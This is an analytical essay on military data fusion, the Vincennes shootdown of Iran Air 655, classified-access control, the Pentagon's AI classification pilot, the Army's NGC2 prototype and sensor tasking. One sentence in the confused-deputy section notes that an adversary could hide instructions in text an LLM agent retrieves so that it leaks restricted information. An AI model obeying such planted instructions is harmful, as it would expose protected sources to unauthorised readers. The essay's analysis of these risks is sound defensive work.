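Here x₁ and x₂ are estimates with several coordinates, and P₁ and P₂ are their covariance matrices, which describe the error in each direction. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software picks the value that makes the resulting uncertainty P smallest. Because the weights ω and 1 − ω add up to one, two copies of an estimate count as one, and repeating the drone's report leaves its error at 100 metres. The method does not understate the error however much the estimates overlap, provided that neither estimate understates its own error.

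Covariance intersection loses precision when the estimates are independent. Suppose one sensor has a typical error of 100 metres from east to west and 400 from north to south, and another has the reverse. Merging them as independent gives an error of 97 metres in each direction. Covariance intersection gives 137 metres, which doubles the area a patrol has to search.

The same idea works for identity if the agent raises each likelihood ratio to a power and the powers add up to one. Three reports with a ratio of 4, each raised to the power of one third, combine to a ratio of 4, and the probability stays at 31%. This is right for three copies of one report, but if three scouts had seen the vehicle independently, the probability should be 88%. Chong, Govaers and Koch mention a less cautious variant, inverse covariance intersection, and say there is little guidance on choosing an algorithm for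 a particular problem. It would be reasonable to rely on tags wherever they survive and reserve covariance intersection for tracks of unknown origin.

### Conventional pipelines and LLM agents

The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, in service since 1998, largely avoids the problem because ships share measurements instead of finished tracks. Bath, Boswell and colleagues (2005), in *Detection Systems Information Fusion*, describe how each ship sends its radar's unfiltered readings of range, bearing and elevation to all the others. Every ship applies the same matching rules and the same Kalman filter, so each produces a nearly identical air picture. A ship can engage a target that only another ship's radar has detected. This account is not independent, because Bath and colleagues work at the laboratory that conceived the system. The design also depends on a fast, jam-resistant network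 that many ground units lack.

Software can fuse radar measurements because they have a fixed format and known errors. Bath and colleagues contrast this with a case where sensors lose track of a car in a city while a voice on the radio mentions a roadblock. A person easily combines the two and guesses which street the driver took. Software could do the same with Bayesian inference, but someone would first have to express the radio message mathematically. When they wrote, people still made most identification decisions in the US military, with automated systems as one input.

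Davidovic (2026) writes in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that LLM agents might fill this gap. In one of her examples, a radar measures a vehicle's speed as 45 mph and a visual tracker measures it as 38 mph. The agent's context includes the fact that it is following trucks off the road grid. It concludes that delay and viewing angle probably explain the difference, and it keeps one track instead of opening two.

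A conventional pipeline would make the same match if its designers had entered suitable errors. With typical errors of 2 and 5 mph, the gap of 7 mph is 1.3 standard deviations, but with errors of 1 mph each it is 4.9, and the software would show two vehicles. The language model would contribute a sensible guess for pairs of sensors that nobody has tuned. Its explanation still needs checking. A Doppler radar measures speed along its line of sight, so viewing angle can only make it read low. Here the radar gave the higher figure, so the angle would have to have affected the camera instead. An agent could make the right match but explain it wrongly, and few readers would notice.

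In Davidovic's other example, a commander says that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks the agent to find out which. The agent notices that three cameras picked up a little blue, consistent with the hostage's clothes, and answers with a probability and its reasons. A conventional pipeline could hardly do this, because nobody would have programmed it to search for blue clothing. However, the agent could count the same evidence more than once. Suppose there are five trucks, and each sighting of blue on one of them multiplies the odds that it holds the hostage by four. If the agent treats the sightings as independent, the probability for that truck rises from 20% to 50% after one sighting and to 94% after three. But if the blue is a tarpaulin, all three cameras have seen the same tarpaulin, and the second and third sightings add almost nothing about the hostage.

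Both examples are illustrations, not reports of trials. Davidovic writes that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed, and she knows of no public evidence that an LLM agent is central to Lattice, Anduril's platform for fusing data from thousands of sensors. She still expects armed forces to adopt such agents, and she objects to their use in lethal operations because they would make human judgement ineffectual. She thinks older software probably just shows the output of the most confident sensor, which seems too harsh given what ARTAS and the Navy's system do.

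The tests of language models as summarisers give some reason for caution, because many of the errors occurred in claims that went beyond the source, and combining a drone film, a patrol report and an intercepted message largely involves making such claims. But those tests used only text, so they don't show how an agent would perform with live sensor data. A more direct test would replay recorded data from an exercise in which the true positions are known, and count false mergers, splits and double-counted reports for both kinds of software.

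Dividing the work between a language model and conventional software looks more promising than replacing one with the other. The language model could turn the radio message about the roadblock into an entry with a place, a time and an identifier, and the conventional software could do the matching and the arithmetic. Someone would still have to supply the likelihood ratio. If the language model produced a ratio of 2 for the scout's report instead of 4, the estimate for the vehicle would be 18% instead of 31%. The staff would need to check the model's ratios against old reports that they now know to be true or false.

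### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the seven-minute flight from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

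*Vincennes* first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, while the frigate *Sides* was following the same aircraft as 4131. The software correctly merged the two tracks under 4131, then reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Captain Rogers of *Vincennes* asked for an update on 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

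The ship's tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily and was at 13,500 feet, flying at about 380 knots, when the first missile hit it. But several crew members reported that it was descending, and *Vincennes* later gave its altitude as 7,800 feet and its speed as 445 knots. The tapes also show that about two minutes before the missile hit, one operator called up track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was then 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots and 11,900 feet. Its speed was close to the one *Vincennes* gave for the airliner, which supports the idea of a mix-up, but a single altitude reading cannot show whether the jet was descending. The investigators could not recover what the captain and his air-defence adviser had called up on their own consoles.

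General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, gave stress and fatigue as another explanation in his endorsement of the investigation. He cited a medical team's idea of "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of an attack reject data that do not fit. *The Vicennes incident*, an analysis from the Naval Postgraduate School, treats the exchanged track numbers as one possible explanation. Both may have contributed, since a crew that expected a dive would have had little reason to question a report of one.

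The identification as a fighter probably began when the crew matched another aircraft's transponder reply to the airliner. Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded queries. About four minutes before the missile hit, an operator read a military code, Mode II 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send a Mode II code, and the ship's main system received only the Mode III code that the airliner's pilot had set. The operator had left his query aimed at the area of Bandar Abbas, where the flight had taken off from an airfield that fighters also used. Unusual atmospheric conditions may have carried a military aircraft's reply from there to the ship.

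This one reading then spread by several routes. The operator announced a possible F-14 on an internal voice channel, a colleague put the label on the large screen, and the captain's air-defence adviser reported an F-14 to the admiral in charge of the task force. The admiral later named that identification among his reasons for agreeing to the attack. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that three other crew members supported the first man's reports of the supposed descent, but that it was not clear whether they reached this view independently.

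The crew may also have greatly overestimated the share of military aircraft in the area if they judged it by the radio challenges US ships had issued. In the month before, US ships in the Gulf had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single regional control centre in one week that July.

On *Sides*, Captain Carlson saw the same aircraft climb without emitting any signals typical of an F-14 and judged that it was an airliner. Track 4131 "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft", according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. Carlson assumed that *Vincennes* had the better picture and did not pass on his assessment. The two ships shared the track but did not exchange their reasons for reaching different conclusions about it.

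Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and that it was still flying towards the ship and not answering warnings. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on data from his ship's own system. Crowe's argument seems convincing for the label but less so for the altitude, because a fast descent towards the ship would have looked much more like an attack than a steady climb along an airway.

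### What an operator should be able to see

The large screens in front of the captain showed an aircraft's course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time, so he had to look at a smaller display or ask someone. Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and giving the captain a way to separate crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays.

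An operator who selects a track should see the source and age of each piece of information, how uncertain it is, and whether it is an observation or an inference. For track 4131, about a minute before the missile hit, such an entry might have looked like this:

| Item | Entry | Observed or inferred | Source and uncertainty | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 11,230 feet, climbing | Observed | Ship's radar and transponder agree | Current |
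| Transponder | Mode III 6760 | Observed | Same code since take-off | Current |
| Transponder | Mode II 1100 | Observed | One reading, may belong to another aircraft | 3 minutes |
| Type | F-14 | Inferred | Rests on the one Mode II reading | 3 minutes |
| Intent | Attack | Inferred | Rests on course, silence, type and spoken reports of a descent | Current |
| Track number | 4131, formerly 4474 | Assigned by software | 4474 now belongs to another aircraft | Changed minutes ago |

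A captain cannot read six lines for each of a hundred tracks during a battle. The map could instead mark inferred identities with a dashed outline and show the full entry only when someone selects the track. It could also show the number of original observations next to the number of reports, so that three copies of a scout's message appear as "3 reports, 1 observation".

With an LLM agent, the display would also need to distinguish observations from inferences in the agent's sentences, because "F-14 descending towards the ship" reads as if someone had observed all of it. Operators should also be able to remove one piece of evidence and see what remains. Without the Mode II reading, track 4131 would have been an unidentified aircraft, climbing inside a civilian air corridor and not answering the radio.

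## Access: deciding who may see what

A display that lists the source of every entry helps the operator, but it can also expose the source. If the allied brigade at the river learns that "possible bridging equipment" comes from a drone image taken at dusk, its officers also learn how well the drone's camera works in poor light. Somebody has to decide whether each reader may see all, part or none of each item. Armed forces do this in steps, and an agent could take over several of them.

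### From label to log

The process starts when the author of a report labels it. American officials use three levels of classification, which Executive Order 13526 defines by the harm to national security that disclosure could be expected to cause: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A few hundred officials have the authority to decide which kinds of facts are classified. They record their decisions in classification guides, which everyone else follows when labeling documents. A label can also list the nations that may see the item.

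When somebody requests the report, the system has to establish who is asking, including their clearance (the highest level the government trusts them with), nationality and current post. This is difficult because the department and the services run several separate systems for identity and access, according to Ryan McArthur of the Pentagon's chief information office in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*. "I can't automate chaos", he told an industry audience. If an officer moved from intelligence to logistics yesterday, one system may still list the old post.

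The system then applies the rules. A clearance alone is not enough, because readers must also need the information for their work. This second condition, called need-to-know, stops a supply officer with a Top Secret clearance from looking up the name of an informant. Many systems give each post a fixed set of permissions, which is role-based access control. Attribute-based access control instead compares facts about the reader, the item, the requested action and the circumstances. A rule for reading the drone image might be:

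release if clearance ≥ level of the image, and nation is on the release list, and assignment = river operation, and the operation is still running.

With this rule, officers get access as soon as they join the operation and lose it when they leave, without anyone editing a list. But the rule depends on accurate data in each field, and "assignment = river operation" is a crude substitute for need-to-know. It lets the operation's cooks see the image and shuts out an engineer elsewhere who could identify the trucks.

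The requester receives the information, a refusal or a redacted version, such as the location without the image. The system should log who asked, what they received and under which rule, partly because investigators may need the record later. It should also check every request instead of trusting anyone who has logged in to the network. In March, the Department of the Air Force (2026) ordered this approach, called zero trust, for systems that handle its most tightly restricted intelligence.

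### Labels and guards between networks

Allies can respect each other's labels only if their software can read them. NATO has two standards for this. STANAG 4774 sets the format of a label, which names the authority whose rules apply, the classification level and any further restrictions. STANAG 4778 sets out how software attaches the label to the data, if necessary with a digital signature that shows whether the label has been changed or swapped. Neither standard provides a way to detect that the author chose the wrong level.

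Armed forces also keep networks of different classification separate. When data must cross between them, a guard inspects each item and passes it only if its label, format and content meet the rules for the receiving network. Some connections use hardware that can send data only from the less secret network to the more secret one.

A guard can easily check fixed fields, but free text is harder because no list of forbidden words will catch "our friend in the engineer battalion says they cross at ten". LLM agents write mostly free text, so they would probably make the guard's job harder. Multi-level security instead keeps data of several levels in one system and shows each user only the permitted part. This reduces the number of transfers between systems but makes security depend more on correct access rules. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports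 that the Air Force has made an automated version of multi-level security a priority in its AI strategy.

### What an agent could take over

Proposing classification labels seems the easiest step to hand to an agent, because it can compare each paragraph with the relevant guide. In AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*, Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, recommends digitising the guides and points to language models as an aid. An agent would apply a guide more consistently than a tired officer. An agent trained on old documents instead would learn the habits of the people who labelled them, who had more reason to worry about leaks than about overclassification.

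An agent would need more context to judge what an ally may see: the sharing agreement, any conditions set by the originator of the information, and what the item reveals beyond its content. The image of the trucks reveals the quality of the camera, but the grid reference alone does not. The agent could draft a version for the ally that contains only the grid reference and let the foreign disclosure officer decide whether to release it.

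Redaction has a similar difficulty. Software finds names and coordinates reliably enough, but a report without the informant's name may still identify them by mentioning a conversation that only two people attended. The agent could test its redaction by trying to work out the missing facts from the remaining text. If it failed, that would be weak evidence that the report was safe to share, since an adversary may know things the agent does not.

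Urgent exceptions are the hardest decisions to delegate to an agent. If the allied brigade is about to drive into the bridging company's escort, its commander needs the location immediately, however it is classified. Executive Order 13526 allows emergency disclosure when lives are in imminent danger, but only an agency head or a person designated by one may authorise it. An agent could respond within seconds, but it usually cannot check whether a request is really urgent, and anyone who learns that claiming urgency gets them access is likely to claim it again. A sensible compromise would let the agent release a narrow, pre-approved set of facts, such as the position of a nearby threat, and alert an officer at the same time.

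### Ten thousand requests a day

Suppose an agent decides 10,000 access requests a day and should grant 9,000 of them. It wrongly refuses 5% of those 9,000 and wrongly grants 0.5% of the other 1,000.

| | Should be granted | Should be refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent releases | 8,550 | 5 | 8,555 |
| Agent refuses | 450 | 995 | 1,445 |

There are 90 wrong refusals for every leak, so the refusals do more harm in total unless a leak is more than 90 times as bad as a wrong refusal. It often will be, because nobody can make an ally's officer forget a document or get a copy back from an adversary. The owner can only change the plan or move the source to safety. The headquarters can reverse a refusal by granting the request later, but some information, such as the location of tonight's crossing point, will be of little use by then.

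Wrong refusals also attract little attention. The reader does not know what the document contained, so may assume the refusal was correct and work with what is available. When the Pentagon restricted access to classified documents during the war with Iran, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon tightens classified access after Iran warnings* noted that it was unclear how this might affect military planning. Officials seldom face consequences for refusing access, though a leak can end their careers.

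Yet wrong refusals are easy to find by review. In this example, 31% of refusals are wrong, so an officer who reviews 100 of them will find about 31 mistakes. An officer who reviews 100 releases has only a 6% chance of finding any of the day's leaks. The staff should therefore review a random sample of refusals and test for leaks by planting requests that the agent should refuse.

The agent can also refer doubtful requests to disclosure officers. If it refers the 1,000 most doubtful requests each day, and each takes an officer three minutes, the work takes 50 hours a day and requires more than six officers on eight-hour shifts. If those requests include 400 of the wrong refusals and four of the leaks, and the officers decide all of them correctly, 50 wrong refusals and one leak remain. This seems worthwhile for a large headquarters, but a brigade could not spare the people.

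### The agent's own permissions

An agent that answers questions for a whole staff needs to read a great deal. Suppose a logistics officer asks it which road the supply convoy should take. The agent finds an informant's report that the officer is not allowed to see and answers, "Avoid the northern road after ten tonight." It has not released the report, but it has revealed information that came only from the informant. If the convoy suddenly changes its route, the enemy may suspect that someone informed.

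Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. He described a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, that had permission to write to a directory that also held the computer's billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler used its own, wider rights to overwrite the file. An LLM agent can make the same mistake when answering an honest question, and an adversary could also cause the mistake by hiding instructions in text the agent retrieves.

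The most direct remedy is to let the agent read only what both it and its current user may see. This makes its answers worse, because without the informant's report, the agent might recommend the northern road. Alternatively, the agent can read everything and give each answer the strictest label of any source it used. But if each source has a 5% chance of being too secret for the reader, a summary of 20 independent sources has a 64% chance of being off limits. For the convoy, it may be better for an intelligence officer who has read the report to order the route closed without giving a reason.

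The agent's memory creates the same problem. If the agent remembers the informant's report from a conversation with the intelligence section, it can use the report hours later in an answer to logistics, so its notes need labels as well. Helper agents also need limits. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent exercises whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander authorised that use.

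A model cannot keep access labels attached to the facts it learns in training. A system can withhold a document from an agent, but it has no reliable way to stop a trained model from using or revealing one fact it has learned. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models on the Pentagon's classified networks have so far only read classified data, not trained on it, and officials plan to try training first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The safe course would be to restrict each trained model to people who may see everything in its training data, which means either many separate models or few users.

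An agent that respects every label can still disclose a secret in pieces. Thursday's fuel deliveries, one battalion's cancelled leave and the closure of a bridge may each be harmless, but a reader who knows all three could infer where and when an attack will begin. Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify such a compilation even if none of its parts is classified. This rule is hard to apply because 30 harmless items can form 4,060 groups of three. An agent could do better than a human officer by comparing each new request with everything the same reader has already received, but this would not help if two readers pooled what they know.

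### The Pentagon's classification pilot

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for labelling classified information across the department, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The Air Force has 180 days, until early April 2027, to start a limited deployment of its Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools. The under secretary for intelligence and security oversees the work. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that the rollout was under way.

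Feinberg argued that outdated procedures produce wrong classifications and trap data in separate systems. In an August notice described in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), the Air Force complained of high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. At two minutes a page, reading that backlog would take one person about 2,600 working years, so some automation seems unavoidable. But if software labelled only one page in a thousand too low, 140,000 pages would lack the protection they need.

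The notice also connects the project to command and control. Intelligence Community News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* quotes the Air Force as saying it wants AI-assisted classification to support joint operations because manual work slows data sharing. Companies had one week to respond.

If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which only designated officials may now make. That could mean a database that records the officials' decisions, which would be a useful reform with modest risk. It could also mean software that makes the decisions, which would transfer to the software a power that the law gives to named people. The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use or whether it had concerns about them.

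Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce labelling errors in both directions, and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for an error to matter much. He also warned that software could make mistakes faster, that an adversary might get information through an ally with weaker security, and that quicker declassification would give outsiders more information to piece together. These views are compatible if the system handles only routine material, leaves the rest to people, and can tell the two apart.

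Faster labelling will not remove every obstacle. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the head of US Space Command said in December 2024 that no weapon system had made it through an almost year-old policy for loosening restrictions on space programmes. If reluctant owners caused the delay, rather than slow paperwork, a faster tool would mainly produce proposals that nobody approves.

### An Army prototype without working access control

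The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners, and said that eight weeks later it had one working in a field test. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo, "We cannot control who sees what". He added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure.

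*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, states that any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One contained 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an adversary might gain lasting, undetectable access and wanted the Army to treat the system as "very high risk". Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes him complaining of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

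Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo had helped the Army sort and reduce the risks. According to dev.ua, officials said they had fixed the problems immediately and that an exercise on 15 September went ahead without delay.

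Security reviews are meant to find such faults in prototypes. Ten days could be enough to switch on access rules that already existed in the software, but writing good rules for every unit and data source would take longer. The Army's statements do not make clear which it did. Palantir's reply does not settle this either, because a platform with no flaws in its code can still show all its data to every user if nobody has set the rules.

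In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide the common data layer, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. By August the platform combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Officials told Axios that every application now undergoes code scans and a risk assessment before use, and that in one test the monitoring tools automatically isolated an application that was behaving oddly. Those measures address the concerns about outside software and some of those about monitoring, but they give less assurance that users see only what they should.

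The memo matters for any agent that runs on a platform like NGC2. A curious soldier with access to every file might open a few dozen in an evening, while an agent with the same access could search every file to answer one question. Without a log, nobody could reconstruct what the agent had read.

### When another nation joins

The Pentagon's plan to link its forces is partly meant to help it share information with allies, according to *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. Richard and colleagues consider a coalition in which each nation runs its own agent system and a coordinating agent combines the outputs. A new national system then joins with its own rules of engagement, classification rules and chain of authorisation. This changes who exchanges information with whom, but engineers may regard the connection as routine, and in the scenario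 no national authority has a say in the change.

Richard and colleagues argue that the connection also makes two things out of date: the certified list of the coalition's systems and the boundary that determined what each nation was responsible for. The partners gain a more consistent picture, but they have more difficulty verifying the information in it and overseeing how others use it. The scenario is hypothetical, but the difficulty would arise even if every system worked as designed.

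Information can flow in six directions among three nations and in twelve among four, and each direction may have its own agreement. The coordinating agent reads contributions from all four nations and writes for all four, so, like Hardy's compiler, it has wider rights than any of its users. A national system may send it a summary in ordinary language that mixes facts for all partners with facts for only one. Unless every sentence keeps its own label, the agent has to guess which facts are for whom.

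The wording of old labels can also cause a leak. Suppose the first three nations have marked thousands of documents "releasable to the coalition". When a fourth joins, the software could immediately open all of them to its officers, although the authors had only the original partners in mind. Labels that name each nation avoid this, but then the newcomer sees none of the older material until somebody reviews it. An agent could sort that backlog and propose which documents to open first, while each nation's disclosure officers decide on the documents it contributed.

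## Sensor tasking: deciding where to look next

Sensor tasking means choosing which sensor observes what, when and in which mode. It therefore determines which reports are available for filtering, fusion and access control. When the collection manager at the river kept the drone over the trucks, nobody filmed the road on the drone's planned route, and no later step can recover what the camera would have recorded there.

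### From a question to a look

Sensor tasking starts with a question from the commander, such as whether the enemy can bridge the river within 48 hours. No sensor can observe the answer directly, so the staff or an agent has to break the question into things a sensor can detect, such as bridging trucks near the bank or unusual fuel deliveries. Each becomes a request with a place, a time and a required level of detail. A request for "activity at the northern crossing" is too vague, because counting trucks and identifying their type require very different images.

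There are usually more requests than sensors, so someone ranks them. The next step is to match each request to a suitable sensor. An ordinary camera is little use at night, an infrared camera may miss a truck whose engine has cooled, and a radar that detects movement will miss parked vehicles. The schedule then has to allow for fuel, weather and airspace, and new information may change the rankings, matches and schedule an hour later.

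*Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management* (Newman and DeSena, 2013) describes the traditional American practice as a 24-hour planning cycle with improvised changes for urgent targets. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where Newman and DeSena work, built software that instead reassigns sensors continuously as the fused picture changes. They argue that tactical plans go stale quickly, and that a daily plan can include only the tasks people knew about when they wrote it. But a daily plan gives an officer time to read it before it takes effect. One shortcut they list would keep some of that benefit by letting the software make only small changes to a plan that decision-makers have already approved.

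### Priorities, quotas and auctions

The simplest way to schedule a sensor is to serve requests in a fixed order of priority. Everyone can predict and check the result. Suppose a drone unit can make 20 looks a day. Each day the operations section sends 18 top-priority requests, and the engineers send four low-priority ones about the state of the roads. The engineers get two looks, and their backlog grows by two requests a day. When fighting picks up and operations sends 20 requests a day, the engineers get nothing, possibly for weeks. They may then start to label their requests as urgent, which makes the labels useless, or they may stop asking, in which case the records will show no unmet demand.

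The scheduler can raise a waiting request's priority over time, or reserve two of the 20 looks for low-priority users. A reserved look will sometimes go to a culvert while something more important happens elsewhere, but the staff knows in advance how much capacity it is giving up.

In an auction, units show how much they need drone time by bidding for it from a weekly budget of points. In one common design, the highest bidder wins but spends only the amount of the second-highest bid. If the engineers bid 30 points, the artillery 22 and logistics 10, the engineers get the drone and spend 22 points. Bidding 25 would not have saved them any points, and bidding below 22 would have lost them the drone. Bids are more informative than priority labels because a unit that exaggerates its need for one request has fewer points left for later ones.

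However, someone still has to decide how many points each unit gets, which amounts to ranking the units. Auctions also work badly when looks are useful only together. A unit that wants to compare a bridge before and after a night of traffic may win the first look but lose the second, wasting its points. It could bid on combinations instead, but 20 looks can form more than a million combinations. Finally, a unit will not bid for a look at a danger it does not suspect.

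Sensors can also divide the work by bargaining. In a doctoral thesis funded by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Johansson (2006) designed a protocol in which mobile sensors negotiate repeatedly over tasks, and tried it on a group of robots. In one simulated problem, the most common bargaining solution did worse than an alternative, but neither was better in general. Johansson also warns that properties that make a solution attractive in economics can become unimportant, or get lost, when someone turns it into an algorithm. The main attraction for armed forces is that such a system does not depend on one central computer. Newman and DeSena report that a decentralised version of their laboratory's software performed as well as the centralised version when the network was intact, and lost performance gradually as links failed.

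### Choosing the most informative look

Priorities and auctions rank looks by who wants them and how badly. An agent can also rank them by how much it expects to learn. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. For an object that is hostile with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the answer is certain. The expected information gain from a look a is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

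IG(a) = H(X) − Σ P(z | a) × H(X | z, a).

X is the object's unknown identity, and the sum runs over each report z that the sensor might return.

Suppose an agent can point a sensor that is right 90% of the time at one of two objects. Object A is hostile with probability 0.5, and object B with probability 0.9. The uncertainty about A is 1 bit, and either report would reduce it to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. The uncertainty about B is already 0.47 bits. There is an 82% chance that the sensor reports "hostile", which raises the probability to 98.8% and leaves 0.10 bits. There is an 18% chance that it reports "not hostile", which lowers the probability to 50% and leaves 1 bit. On average 0.26 bits remain, so the gain is 0.21 bits. An agent that maximises information gain therefore looks at A.

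This ignores what the headquarters will do with the answer. Suppose any error about A has a loss of 1. For B, which is on a road that refugees use, missing a hostile vehicle also has a loss of 1, but treating a civilian one as hostile has a loss of 20. Without another look, treating B as hostile has an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and treating it as civilian has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The headquarters should therefore treat B as civilian even though it is probably hostile. After a report of "hostile", the chance that B is civilian is only 1.2%, so treating it as hostile has an expected loss of about 0.24. After "not hostile", treating it as civilian has an expected loss of 0.5. Weighted by how likely each report is, the expected loss after a look is 0.29, down from 0.9.

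| | Object A | Object B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is hostile | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected information gain | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Expected cost of deciding now | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Expected cost after one look | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Saving from the look | 0.40 | 0.61 |

To reduce the expected loss from errors the most, the agent should look at B. Newman and DeSena's software points its sensors using a measure of this kind, which they call expected risk reduction. This measure can differ even more from information gain. If every error about B carried a loss of 1, as for A, a look at B would still yield 0.21 bits but would not reduce the expected loss. The headquarters would keep treating B as hostile after a report of "hostile". After a report of "not hostile", the odds would be even, so changing its decision would not help.

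The result depends heavily on the figure of 20. If the figure for treating a civilian as hostile is 5, the look at B saves 0.36 and A comes first again. B is the better choice for any figure between about 5.5 and 41. Newman and DeSena describe such figures as subjective parameters that rest on the operator's judgement. The operator seems too junior to set this one, because it determines how many missed hostile vehicles the force would accept to avoid treating one civilian as hostile. That is a command decision, so the commander should set or approve the figure, even if it appears on a settings page. The software could show how far the figure would have to change before the drone went elsewhere.

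### Planning several looks ahead

Suppose the commander raises the penalty for treating a civilian as hostile to 100. A single look at B now has no value, because treating B as civilian is the better choice even after a report of "hostile". That report leaves a 1.2% chance that B is civilian, so treating B as hostile has an expected penalty of 1.2, while treating it as civilian has an expected penalty slightly below 1. An agent that has two looks and plans them one at a time will look at A first, which reduces the expected penalty by 0.40. Using the second look on either object would then bring no further reduction.

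An agent that plans both looks together does better. It looks at B first. If the report is "hostile", it looks at B again, and a second "hostile" reduces the chance of a civilian to about 0.14%, which is low enough to act on. If the first report is "not hostile", it uses the second look on A. This plan saves 0.70 on average. Both figures depend on the errors in the two looks at B being independent, so the second look at B should be from another angle or with another type of sensor.

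The general form of this problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each change and each report, and a reward. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the true state, only reports about it. It therefore plans with a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state. The value of the best plan with n steps left is

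Vₙ(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + γ Σ P(z | b, a) Vₙ₋₁(b′)].

R is the immediate reward for action a, b′ is the belief after report z, and γ, a number up to 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The agent solves this from the last step backwards.

No realistic headquarters can compute an exact solution. Five sensors that can each observe any of 20 objects have 3.2 million possible assignments per step, and looking three steps ahead gives more than 10¹⁹ sequences, not counting the different reports the sensors could return. Newman and DeSena's software therefore plans the aircraft's routes a few steps ahead, carrying out only the first step of each plan before calculating a new one. It then points the sensors one step at a time and replans every few seconds. Newman and DeSena found that planning three or fewer steps ahead was often enough.

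In simulations from 2009, aircraft under this kind of control tracked ground vehicles with much smaller errors than aircraft flying fixed loops, and the tracker was less likely to confuse vehicles whose paths crossed. Fixed loops are a weak baseline, though, because a human operator would move the aircraft when something happened. The simulations also didn't model how buildings block a sensor's view, which matters a great deal in cities, where such tracking is hardest.

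Davidovic expects LLM agents to task further sensors on their own when their confidence in an answer is low, and thinks they will probably choose better than people because they can process more data. The second claim doesn't follow, because in the example with objects A and B, the choice depended on well-founded probabilities and on how serious each error would be, and more data helps only with the probabilities. As with fusion, the language model could write the requests and leave the scheduling to conventional software.

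### Areas where nothing seems to happen

A reward for improving known tracks gives an agent no reason to look at an empty road. Newman and DeSena's solution is to place "pseudo-tracks" in unwatched areas, which stand for objects that might be there. The agent scores them in the same way as real tracks. A search that finds nothing lowers a pseudo-track's probability π, and afterwards it grows back towards a ceiling:

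dπ/dt = (π_max − π) / τ.

Suppose the ceiling for a stretch of road is 20%, the sensor detects 90% of vehicles, and τ is six hours. A search that finds nothing reduces the probability from 20% to about 2%. The probability rises to 13% after six hours and 18% after twelve, so the road becomes worth searching again.

The same technique helps find objects that the sensors have lost. In one of Newman and DeSena's examples, a satellite moves from a low orbit to a much higher one and disappears from the catalogue. The software spreads pseudo-tracks over the region where the satellite could have gone, which draws the sensors there until one finds it.

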